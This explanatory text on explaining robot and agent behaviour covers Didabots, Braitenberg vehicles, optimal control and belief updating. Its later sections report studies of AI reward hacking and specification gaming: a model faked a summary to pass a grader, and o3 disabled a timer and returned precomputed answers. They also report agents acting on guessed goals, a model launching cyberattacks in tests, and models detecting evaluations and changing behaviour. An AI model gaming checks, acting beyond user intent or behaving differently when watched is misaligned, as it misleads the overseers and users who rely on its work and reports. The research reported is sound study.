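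Modules can also produce an orderly series of actions without exchanging any messages. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes Herbert, a robot that took empty drinks cans from people's desks. One module drove Herbert until its arm was in line with a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's modules started moving it when they detected that the wheels had stopped. The fingers closed when anything broke an infrared beam between them, and the arm then drew back. As a result, Herbert would take a can that a person handed to it, even though it had no module for accepting things from people. A visitor might well describe this behaviour as accepting a gift.

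### Behaviour that is not written in the controller

The best-known illustration is the ant that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described in *The Sciences of the Artificial* in 1969. It walks home across a beach along a path so irregular that it would be hard to describe geometrically. Simon argued that the path's complexity comes mostly from the beach, because the ant heads roughly for home and turns aside whenever something is in its way. Brooks made this the first of his design principles, and added that it may be the observer who attributes complexity to the creature. The path also depends on the ant's size, since an ant as big as a dog could follow the same rule and walk home in almost a straight line by stepping over the pebbles.

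A robot's body can sometimes produce behaviour without a controller. Pfeifer and Scheier mention walking machines that have no electronic control and depend entirely on physics. *No-brainer* describes simulated soft robots that also have no controller. Their body plans came from an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the better ones. Conditions around these robots change the shape of their bodies, and the new shape makes them move in a different direction.

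In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined machines with a light sensor and a wheel on each side, and only wires connecting the sensors to the wheels. Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 8 and the right sensor reads 5.

| Wiring | Left wheel speed | Right wheel speed | What the vehicle does | Braitenberg's word for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
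| Each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side | 8 | 5 | Turns right, away from the lamp | Fear |
| Each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side | 5 | 8 | Turns left and drives at the lamp, faster and faster | Aggression |
| Each sensor slows the wheel on its own side from a top speed of 10 | 2 | 5 | Turns left, slows down and stops facing the lamp | Love |

Braitenberg's vehicles showing "fear" and "aggression" differ only in whether the two wires connecting their sensors to their motors cross. He thought that people who could see only the movements would usually guess at a more complicated mechanism.

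### The Didabots

Braitenberg's vehicles were thought experiments. In 1996, Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst reported similar experiments with real robots, the Didabots, in an arena scattered with cubes. According to Pfeifer, whose laboratory in Zurich studied them, each robot used two sensors, at the front left and front right, with a range of about 20 centimetres. Its whole program was to drive forward and, when one sensor detected something, to turn towards the other side.

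The cubes were small enough to fit between the two sensors' fields of view, so a robot that met a cube head on did not detect it and pushed it along. The robot kept pushing until the cube slid off to one side or a sensor detected another cube. When a sensor detected another cube, the robot turned away and left the two cubes together. Two cubes are easier to run into than one, so a third was now more likely to end up beside them. Over time the robots gathered the cubes into two clusters, with some stray cubes left along the walls. Pfeifer writes that nobody can predict exactly where the clusters will form, but that one or two will almost certainly appear in an arena of those proportions.

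The heaps therefore depend on the robots' blind spot straight ahead. If an engineer added a forward-facing sensor and kept the rule of turning away from anything detected, the robots would turn away from cubes in front of them instead of pushing them, and no heaps would form.

Unlike the Didabots, some robots have controllers designed to make heaps. The University of Sheffield's *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute* describes experiments with robots that could not store earlier readings or do arithmetic. Across ten trials with five robots and 20 objects, an average of 86.5% of the objects were in one cluster after ten minutes. The robots could do the task without being able to tell an object from another robot, but they did it significantly better when they could. Like the Didabots, the Sheffield robots have no representation of a heap, but an evolutionary algorithm produced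 their controllers specifically to gather objects.

Both groups of robots change their surroundings, and those changes affect what the robots do next. Engineers are still working with this effect. AlphaGalileo's *Simple Robots That Collectively Build and Excavate Are Inspired By Ants*, a press release about a 2026 Harvard study, reports that simple robots following local rules can complete complex building tasks without central control. L. Mahadevan, who led the study, calls this "exbodied intelligence" because it arises partly from the robots' continuing interaction with a changing environment.

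### The frame-of-reference problem

When Pfeifer asks people what the Didabots are doing, they often answer that the robots are cleaning up or trying to get the cubes into clusters. He accepts the first answer as a description of what an observer sees, but the second worries him because "trying" attributes an intention that the robots' designers know they did not program.

The frame-of-reference problem is the mistake of treating an observer's description of behaviour as an account of the mechanism that produces it. Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, distinguishes the designer's preconceptions, the robot's interaction with its environment, and an observer's theories about patterns in what the robot does. Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005), in *New Robotics*, give three warnings based on this problem. Designers should be clear about whether they are describing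 the world from the robot's point of view, the observer's or their own. They should not try to reduce behaviour to an internal mechanism, because behaviour always results from a system and its environment together, and they should not infer a complex mechanism from complex behaviour.

The second warning is easy to overstate. Somebody who knew everything about a Didabot's circuits could predict the heaps if they also knew the size of the cubes, as with the tank and its float valve, but they could not predict them from the circuits alone.

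Designers, like observers, can misdescribe what a robot is disposed to do. Pfeifer says that the Didabots were programmed to avoid obstacles, yet a robot that drives into a cube and pushes it across the floor is not avoiding it. "Avoid obstacles" describes what the programmers intended. The program's actual rule is to turn away from whichever side produces a sensor reading, and only this description covers both the swerving and the pushing. The robots would keep this tendency even in an arena with no cubes, so an observer who called them tidy would be right to look for a stable disposition but wrong about which one they have.

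### When a robot does have a goal

People who build planning robots can reply that none of this applies to their machines. In classical planning, as Clancey describes it, the robot's memory holds descriptions of regularities in the world and in its own behaviour, and the program interprets them as instructions. Shakey, a robot developed at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, had a planning program called STRIPS, and one of its test problems was to push three boxes together. STRIPS stored the goal as a logical statement that the first box was next to the second and the second next to the third, then searched for a series of actions that would make the statement true. Saying that such a system is trying to put the boxes together therefore describes how it works.

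The reply is a good one, and accepting it does not require rejecting Brooks's designs. Allen's third layer stored a goal. Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, built a map in which each landmark had its own small group of modules, linked to those of neighbouring landmarks. When somebody pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread from that landmark through the links and guided the robot there. Stanley, the driverless car that won a 2005 desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, combined layers with planning, according to Wooldridge and colleagues. The important question is whether something in the machine represents the outcome and helps to determine the action.

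A robot's explicit goal may explain only part of what an observer sees. Pfeifer retells a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot whose battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot plans to save the battery by pulling out the wagon that carries it. The bomb is on the same wagon, so it comes out too and explodes. Somebody watching from the corridor might think the robot was removing the bomb, or even attacking them, although its goal was only to save the battery.

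Clancey adds a reservation about the contents of a robot's memory. The designer chose the symbols and decided what they stand for, so a line of code labelled "goal" is not proof that the robot has one. The label has to correspond to something that does the work of a goal, and this can be tested. Compare the Didabots with an imaginary planning robot that keeps a map of the cubes and has the goal of putting them all in one heap. The mechanisms imply the following:

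| Change | Didabots | Planning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody scatters a finished heap | Gather the cubes again | Gathers the cubes again |
| An engineer adds a sensor that points straight ahead | Stop making heaps | Continues to make heaps |
| All the cubes are already in one heap | Keep driving around | Stops, because it has reached its goal |
| Somebody moves a cube that the robot has mapped while it is out of sensor range | Do nothing differently until they meet the cube | Drives to the cube's old position |

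The test in the first row is the one most people would think of, but it doesn't separate the two. The Didabots restore an outcome after a disturbance because the same process starts again from a new arrangement, even though this looks purposeful. The second test works better because it changes something that affects the Didabots' mechanism but doesn't matter to the supposed goal. In the last row, the planning robot makes a mistake that reveals its map. Allen made a similar mistake when it headed for a place beyond a wall. A machine that reacted only to its current sonar readings would have had nothing to steer it there.

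None of these results would be conclusive alone. For example, a planning robot with a faulty map might also keep driving around a finished heap. An engineer with access to the controller can test more directly by changing only the stored goal. Pressing a different button on Toto sends it from the same starting point to a different place. The Didabots have no equivalent setting, so an engineer who wanted the heap in a particular corner would have to change the robots' rule or sensors, the cubes, or the shape of the arena.

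## The objective: what the system is set to achieve

Engineers can often change a system's objective without changing anything else, as they did when they pressed a different button on Toto. In many systems the objective is a formula, and changing one number in it can change what the system does, even though its sensors, information and available actions stay the same.

The parcel robot is a simple case because it makes only one decision per trip. Its designers set it to minimise expected time, so it took the short corridor, which averages 4.4 minutes, and not the long one, which takes 5. Suppose they now add a penalty of 20 for arriving after six minutes, which counts as much as 20 extra minutes of travel. The short corridor takes 10 minutes on the 30% of trips when something is blocking it, so the expected costs become:

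Short corridor: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (10 + 20) = 1.4 + 9.0 = 10.4

Long corridor: 5

The robot now takes the long corridor on every trip, although its belief about the short corridor has not changed. The clerk who called it reckless might now call it cautious. A much smaller penalty would have had the same effect, since the total for the short corridor is 4.4 plus 0.3 times the penalty, which exceeds the long corridor's total of 5 when the penalty exceeds 2.

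Penalties for lateness do not always make robots cautious. If the deadline were four minutes, the robot would always be late by the long corridor, which would score 25. It would go back to risking the short corridor because that would still have the lower score, 10.4.

### Optimal policies

Most systems make a series of decisions, and each one affects the situations they face later. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of every possible next state and reward after each action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto propose that maximising the expected total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. They call this the reward hypothesis.

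A state is "Markov" if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives the example of a model that records a robot's position but not its velocity. This model is inadequate because a fast-moving robot and a stationary one in the same place have different futures.

Rewards that come later usually count for less. Engineers multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. At least one exists if the numbers of states, actions and rewards are finite.

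The values under an optimal policy, written v*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

v*(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v*(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, and p is the probability that the action leads to next state s′ and reward r. The sum covers every possible next state and reward. The value of a state is the highest average total that any action can give, where the total is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Lall's Stanford lecture *Linear quadratic regulator* explains the same idea with air fares. The cheapest fare from San Francisco to New York is the smallest total you can get by adding the fare for a flight out of San Francisco to the cheapest fare onwards from where it lands.

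Sutton and Barto's own example is a robot that collects empty drinks cans and has a battery that is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and it can recharge if the battery is low. Searching with a low battery may run it flat, in which case somebody has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3. The textbook leaves most of the other numbers open. Suppose that a search finds 2 cans on average and waiting brings 1, with a reward of 1 per can. Suppose also that a search has a 50% chance of using up a charge level, taking the battery from high to low or from low to flat, and that γ = 0.9. Solving the Bellman equations gives a value of 13.79 for a high battery and 12.41 for a low one. When the battery is low, the options compare as follows:

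| Action | Expected next reward | Discounted value of what follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 0 | 12.41 | 12.41 |
| Wait | 1 | 11.17 | 12.17 |
| Search | −0.5 | 11.79 | 11.29 |

Recharging is the best action even though it earns no immediate reward. If the designers removed the penalty for a rescue, the expected next reward from searching would rise from −0.5 to 1. Searching would then be the best action, and the robot would continue until its battery ran flat, which an observer might describe as careless or hard-working.

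### One number that makes a machine brisk or sluggish

Control engineers usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. Their standard example is the linear quadratic regulator, in which the state changes by a linear rule and the costs are squares. Suppose a robot arm is x millimetres from its target and moves by u at each step, so that the next x is x + u. The cost is the sum, over all steps, of

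q x² + r u²

where q is the price of being away from the target and r is the price of moving. A large movement gets the arm to the target sooner but costs more effort.

Lall shows that the lowest achievable cost from any position is itself quadratic, so for this arm it has the form p x² for some number p. The Bellman equation is then

p x² = q x² + minᵤ [r u² + p(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative of the bracket with respect to u to zero gives 2ru + 2p(x + u) = 0, and therefore

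u = −Kx, where K = p/(r + p)

The arm should always cover the same fraction K of the remaining distance, which engineers call the feedback gain. Putting this back into the Bellman equation leaves p² − qp − qr = 0, whose positive solution is

p = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2

With q = r = 1, p is 1.618 and the gain is 0.618. With r = 10 and q still at 1, p is 3.702 and the gain is 0.270. An arm that starts 100 millimetres from its target moves like this:

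| Step | Distance left with r = 1 (mm) | Distance left with r = 10 (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 38.2 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 28.4 |

The first arm is within a millimetre of the target after 5 steps and the second after 15. The arms are identical except for one number, which makes the first look brisk and the second sluggish. Only the ratio of q to r matters, since multiplying both by the same amount does not change the gain.

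The weights can also determine what kind of movement an observer sees. Lee analyses a machine with momentum, whose controller sets its acceleration. If the objective penalises distance from the target and effort but not velocity, the best controller overshoots the target slightly and comes back. With weights of 1 on both distance and effort, the overshooting stops once the weight on velocity reaches 2. The overshoot, which can look like overeagerness, results from a velocity penalty that was left out or set too low.

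Such weights may not show what the designers care about, because engineers may choose them to produce a particular behaviour. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, emphasises that engineers design cost functions rather than find them in the problem. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how they refine a cost function repeatedly until the system meets its specifications. For example, an engineer may have chosen r = 10 only because the arm rattled at r = 1. The weight then explains why the arm moves slowly, but the engineer chose it to get slower movement.

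### Intended, written and acted on

People can mean three different things by a system's objective: what its designers or users intend, what they write down, and what the system acts on. For example, the parcel robot's owners intend staff to have their parcels when they need them. The engineers write a formula that includes travel time and a penalty for arriving after six minutes, but leaves out whether the parcel is intact and whether anybody is there to receive it. If they forget to recompute the robot's policy after adding the penalty, the robot will keep taking the short corridor, in line with the old formula. Anybody who predicts its route from the new formula will then be wrong.

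The gap between the intended objective and the written one is an old concern. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find ways to take them at the cost of losing the game. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of programming tasks for AI agents, is designed to measure this gap. The agents build whole programs, from small data-reading tools to operating system kernels. They can check their work against one set of tests, which represents the written objective. A second, hidden set represents the intended one. A program that passes the visible tests but fails many of the hidden ones has met the written objective without doing the job. People also wrote the hidden tests, so they only approximate the intention.

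*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, as an action that scores highly on an evaluation but that developers or users did not intend. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to complete a series of tasks, each described in its own text file. The prompt explained that a program would check loosely whether every task had an answer in the right basic format. One file, which should have contained an article to summarise, was empty. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found this, it read the scoring program and made up a summary in the format that would pass. The summary met the written objective in full, although nobody could have wanted it.

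Other models behaved the same way on other tasks. Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In one setting, a customer service assistant was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers compared how often it left out the link for angry customers and for friendly ones, because a single omission could have been an oversight. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or giving them a way to abandon the task, substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

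METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides evidence that, in at least one case, a model did not simply misunderstand what people wanted. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already calculated the correct answer, and o3 wrote a program that found and returned this answer. The program also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

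On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its actions did match the user's intentions, so it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. METR also suggests that models may treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. But the chip example shows that a model can describe the intended objective correctly without acting on it.

o3 gamed the scoring more than 43 times as often in one collection of tasks as in another. METR's first suggestion is that o3 could see the entire scoring function in the first collection, though those tasks may also have been harder, and the software around the model was different. METR adds that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests, so it was probably showing a tendency it learned in training, like the car that brakes after penalties have stopped.

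### Systems that may not be optimising anything

Explaining behaviour by an objective works well for the robot arm because somebody calculated its gain from a cost. Suppose instead that an engineer had simply typed in a gain of 1.5. An arm that starts 100 millimetres from its target would be 50 millimetres past it after one step, then 25 short, then 12.5 past, and would soon settle on the target. An onlooker would say it was trying to get there. Yet no positive q and r could produce this gain, because p/(r + p) is always less than 1. Lee finds that some controllers for machines with momentum also settle reliably without minimising any cost of the form he considers. A more complicated formula might fit the arm's movements, but it would have played no part in producing them.

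Even systems built to optimise an objective usually only approximate the best solution. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their time. A strange move by a backgammon program may therefore result from shortcuts in its calculations rather than from the objective its designers set.

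With an agent that runs on a language model, the user typically writes the objective as text, such as "put a clean mug on the shelf". Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested what happens when that text is missing. They took 400 moments from recorded sessions in three simulated environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At each moment they replaced the task with "xxxx" and kept the earlier actions, the current observation and the operating instructions. The prompt asked for some analysis followed by either an action or a question to the user. Five models gave ten responses each to every moment, which made 20,000 responses in all. The percentages that were actions, and not requests for the missing task, were:

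| Model | Household chores | Science experiments | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

Whether an agent acted depended largely on whether the situation suggested a next step. For example, if it has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. In household situations like this, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted in 28.9%.

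These rates don't prove that the models had no objective. The models could still see the earlier actions, which are often a good clue to the task, and some actions, such as looking around, would help with almost any task. A person who took over a half-finished chore might also carry on without asking. But a wrong guess could cost the user money. In one shopping session, the last recorded action selected grey curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal, assumed that the user must have asked for grey, and bought them. In 920 of its 960 shopping actions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged that the requirements were missing. Liu and colleagues used another model as a judge, and it classified all 920 as depending on the missing details.

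The wording of the task still mattered. In another experiment, the researchers removed part of the instructions for science tasks, such as which result belonged with which box, but let the agents ask for the missing information. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 84% of the tasks with full instructions and 52% with incomplete ones. In 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with full instructions but failed with incomplete ones, it didn't ask for the missing information.

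A stricter test is to change only the goal, as with Toto's buttons. Liu and colleagues tested seven smaller models this way, before and after training them to imitate recorded sessions. They replaced the task in a recorded session with a complete new one for which the next recorded action was wrong, then counted how often the models took that action anyway. Before the training, no model did so in more than 10% of its responses in any environment. Afterwards the rates ranged from 6.6% to 55%, and they had risen in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Imitation may have this effect because a model can often predict the next recorded action from the previous ones, without using the task.

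The researchers also trained one model on examples that restated the task before every action, and the problem remained. In one case this model was holding a phone beside a drawer when its new task was to put two phones in a safe. It restated the task correctly and then put the phone in the drawer.

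## Information: what the system observes and believes

Two systems with the same objective can behave differently because they have different information. The parcel robot takes the short corridor because it can't see whether the corridor is blocked. If it knew a crate was there, it would go the long way, even though its designers' wishes hadn't changed.

An environment is partially observable when a system's observations don't fully determine the environment's state. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process. It has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus the probability of each observation in each state. Since the system cannot observe the state directly, its policy has to be based on a belief about the state.

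### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule gives the new belief after an observation. It multiplies the old probability of each possible state by the probability of making that observation in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the parcel robot's belief is 0.3 for blocked and 0.7 for clear. It then gets a sensor that is right 80% of the time, and the sensor reports a blockage.

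Blocked: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

Clear: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The total is 0.38, so the probability of a blockage is now 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. It is below 0.8 because blockages are fairly rare, and many of the sensor's reports of them are false alarms.

The state can also change between observations. The full rule therefore predicts the next state before it takes the observation into account:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

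Here b is the old belief, a the action, o the observation and b′ the new belief. The sum runs over every state s the system might have been in, and the division rescales the result. If there is a 50% chance that somebody clears a blockage in the next minute, and no new one appears, the robot's belief that there is a blockage should fall from 0.63 to about 0.32, even without another sensor reading.

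If the model's probabilities are right, the belief contains everything in the system's history that matters for its next decision. Two robots with different pasts but the same belief can therefore share an optimal action.

Some engineers of safety-critical systems use sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. In *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, Rakow (2022) represents a car's belief as the set of situations the car considers possible, and requires the car to succeed whatever its environment does. In Rakow's example, the car's goal is to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car is fast, it will be out of the way in time, but if it is slow, turning will cause a collision. The first car can't detect the other's speed, but it can detect colours, and its engineers have programmed it to believe that red cars are fast and blue ones are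 slow.

The car's sensor swaps the two colours at a distance, so the car starts with a false belief about whether to turn. It first drives forward in either case, and by the time it has to choose, it is close enough for the sensor to work. A record of the car's movements would not show that its belief had ever been wrong.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, use a small problem to show how an agent can trade off acting against gathering information. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At first, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which gives a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time.

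If the probability of a tiger behind a door is p, opening that door is worth, on average,

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

A simple agent might compare this with −1, the cost of listening once more. Opening is better when 10 − 110p is greater than −1, which means when p is below 0.1. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left each time:

| Reports so far | Chance of a tiger on the right | Value of opening the right door | Choice |
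|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 | Listen |
| One | 0.15 | −6.5 | Listen |
| Two | 0.03 | 6.7 | Open the right door |

The 0.03 comes from Bayes' rule: 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.85²) = 0.0225 / 0.745. If the two reports disagree, they cancel out and the agent starts again from 0.5. It therefore listens at least twice, and about 2.7 times on average.

With a sensor that is right 95% of the time, the agent opens the door after a single report, because the chance of a tiger is then 0.05 and opening is worth 4.5. It has the same objective and follows the same rule as the agent that listened twice. An onlooker would probably call it less careful, and it does meet the tiger more often, in 5% of games rather than 3%.

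The rule is a shortcut, and not a very good one. The agent with the better sensor averages 3.5 per game and the one with the worse sensor 4.0, although better hearing should help. This happens because the one-step comparison counts the penalty for another report but ignores the safer choice that the report might allow. If the game ends when a door opens, an agent that plans ahead fully waits until one side leads by three reports with the 85% sensor, and by two with the 95% sensor. The agent with the better sensor still stops listening sooner, but it now averages 7.5, compared with 5.2 for the other.

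### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected result of deciding with it, minus the expected result of deciding without it. Suppose a perfect sensor shows the parcel robot whether the short corridor is blocked before it sets off. It takes the short corridor on the 70% of trips when that is clear and the long one on the other 30%:

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9 minutes

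Without the sensor the average was 4.4 minutes, so the information saves an average of 1.5 minutes per trip. If taking the reading delayed the robot by two minutes, guessing would be faster.

Information has value only if it could change what the system does. The short corridor takes 2 + 8p minutes on average when the chance of a blockage is p, so the robot should switch to the long one when p exceeds 0.375. With the 80% sensor, a report of a blockage raises p to 0.63 and the robot switches, which brings the average down to 3.6 minutes. A sensor that is right only 55% of the time would raise p to 0.34. The robot would be more worried, so to speak, but would still take the short corridor, so the sensor is worth nothing to it. Nobody watching the robot's route could tell that its belief had changed. (For some decisions, a diagram of what influences what is enough to show that a piece of information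 can have no value.)

A perfect sensor also removes a difference in behaviour that seemed to come from the objective. Without a sensor, the robot with a penalty for arriving after six minutes always went the long way, and the robot without the penalty always went the short way. With one, both take the short corridor when it is clear and the long one when it is not, as does the robot with a four-minute deadline, so an observer can no longer tell from their routes which objective each one has. The clerk's words "reckless" and "cautious" described how the robots' objectives made them act when they did not know whether the short corridor was clear.

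### Two controllers that know different things

In 1968 the mathematician Hans Witsenhausen showed how complicated good behaviour can become when two controllers have different information. His system is linear and its penalties are quadratic, as with the robot arm that always covers the same fraction of the remaining distance. If a single controller remembers everything it has seen and any noise follows a bell curve, a linear rule like the arm's is the best possible.

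In Witsenhausen's problem, two controllers act one after the other with the shared aim of bringing a number close to zero. The first observes the number exactly but is penalised for any change it makes. The second can change the number without penalty but gets only a noisy reading of it. Their rules can be chosen together beforehand, but the controllers can't communicate afterwards.

Witsenhausen proved that a nonlinear pair of rules can outperform the best linear pair. The first controller can, for example, move the number to the nearest of several widely spaced values. If the agreed values are multiples of 10 and the number is 23, the first controller moves it to 20, a small change that incurs little penalty. The second controller gets a noisy reading of 22, infers that the true number is almost certainly 20, and subtracts 20.

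If the number had been 27, the first controller would have raised it to 30. This would seem perverse to an onlooker who knew that both controllers were designed to bring the number near zero. The first controller acts this way because the second cannot read the number exactly. If it could, it would bring the number to zero by itself without penalty, and the first would do nothing. To explain one component's behaviour, an engineer may therefore need to know what information the others have.

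### Belief and action in a language model

A language model's observations are its prompt, the results from its tools and anything else in the conversation. It may also infer things about its setting that nobody has stated, such as whether a user is a child or a database is real. Unlike the tiger agent, it has no list of probabilities that engineers can read, so they have to estimate its beliefs.

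In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, in a small maze presented as text. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole maze at every step, so hidden information could not explain the model's mistakes. The experiment covered 3,194 decisions.

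The researchers estimated beliefs with probes, which are small programs trained to read facts, such as the model's position in the maze, from its internal activity. They estimated preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the state values that best explain the model's choices. They could then check whether each move was the best one given these estimates. The belief–action gap is the value lost by choosing a worse move.

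The parcel robot shows how this differs from a lack of information. Suppose it still has no sensor, believes that there is a 30% chance of a blockage, and goes the long way anyway. It takes 5 minutes, against an average of 2.9 for a robot that can see the corridor. Of the 2.1 minutes lost, 0.6 is a belief–action gap, because its own belief favoured the short corridor at 4.4 minutes. The other 1.5 is the value of the information it lacked. Okcu and colleagues divided the model's losses in the same way, once when it had to answer immediately and once after it had reasoned in writing:

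| Average loss, in units of estimated value | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information about the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best moves under its estimated beliefs, although the estimates became less precise. The position probe identified the exact square in 34.8% of new states before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from a more precise representation of the maze.

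The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A poor estimate of the model's preferences makes its moves look inconsistent, so some of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit rather than better decisions. Okcu and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes show only that information can be recovered from the model, not that the model uses it.

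Other parts of the study do not depend on the estimated values. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through. They also asked it six questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any of the answers was correct. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked and tried to go that way anyway.

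The model's own writing had much more influence. When the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt. The prompt still contained the correct maze. Once a model has written some reasoning, that text is part of what it observes, and here it often affected the move more than the maze did.

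A system's answer to a direct question is uncertain evidence about the belief behind its action. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often launched cyberattacks in test scenarios, even where it said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may also infer that somebody is testing it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, whether or not the inference is correct. Clues could include an implausible company name or a password left where only a test-writer would leave it.

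Such suspicions are now routine in some of the strongest models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its latest tests in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In an earlier study of sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, also found evaluation awareness in a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, which it gave a score of 60%.

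The 96% figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility. It does not measure how often the model was convinced, or how often the thought changed what it did. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the latter. Investigators examined the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the result as 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

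To measure how a model's beliefs about its setting affect its behaviour, a tester has to change those beliefs and keep the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried this on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. peralice added one line to the top of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Although Fable 5.2 behaved well in obvious traps, it also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws.

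In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models they studied did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think they are being tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the test's purpose.

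Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially. True and false descriptions had opposite effects. A model's beliefs about what its testers want seem to matter more than whether it thinks it is being tested. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned a benchmark and described it as measuring behaviour.

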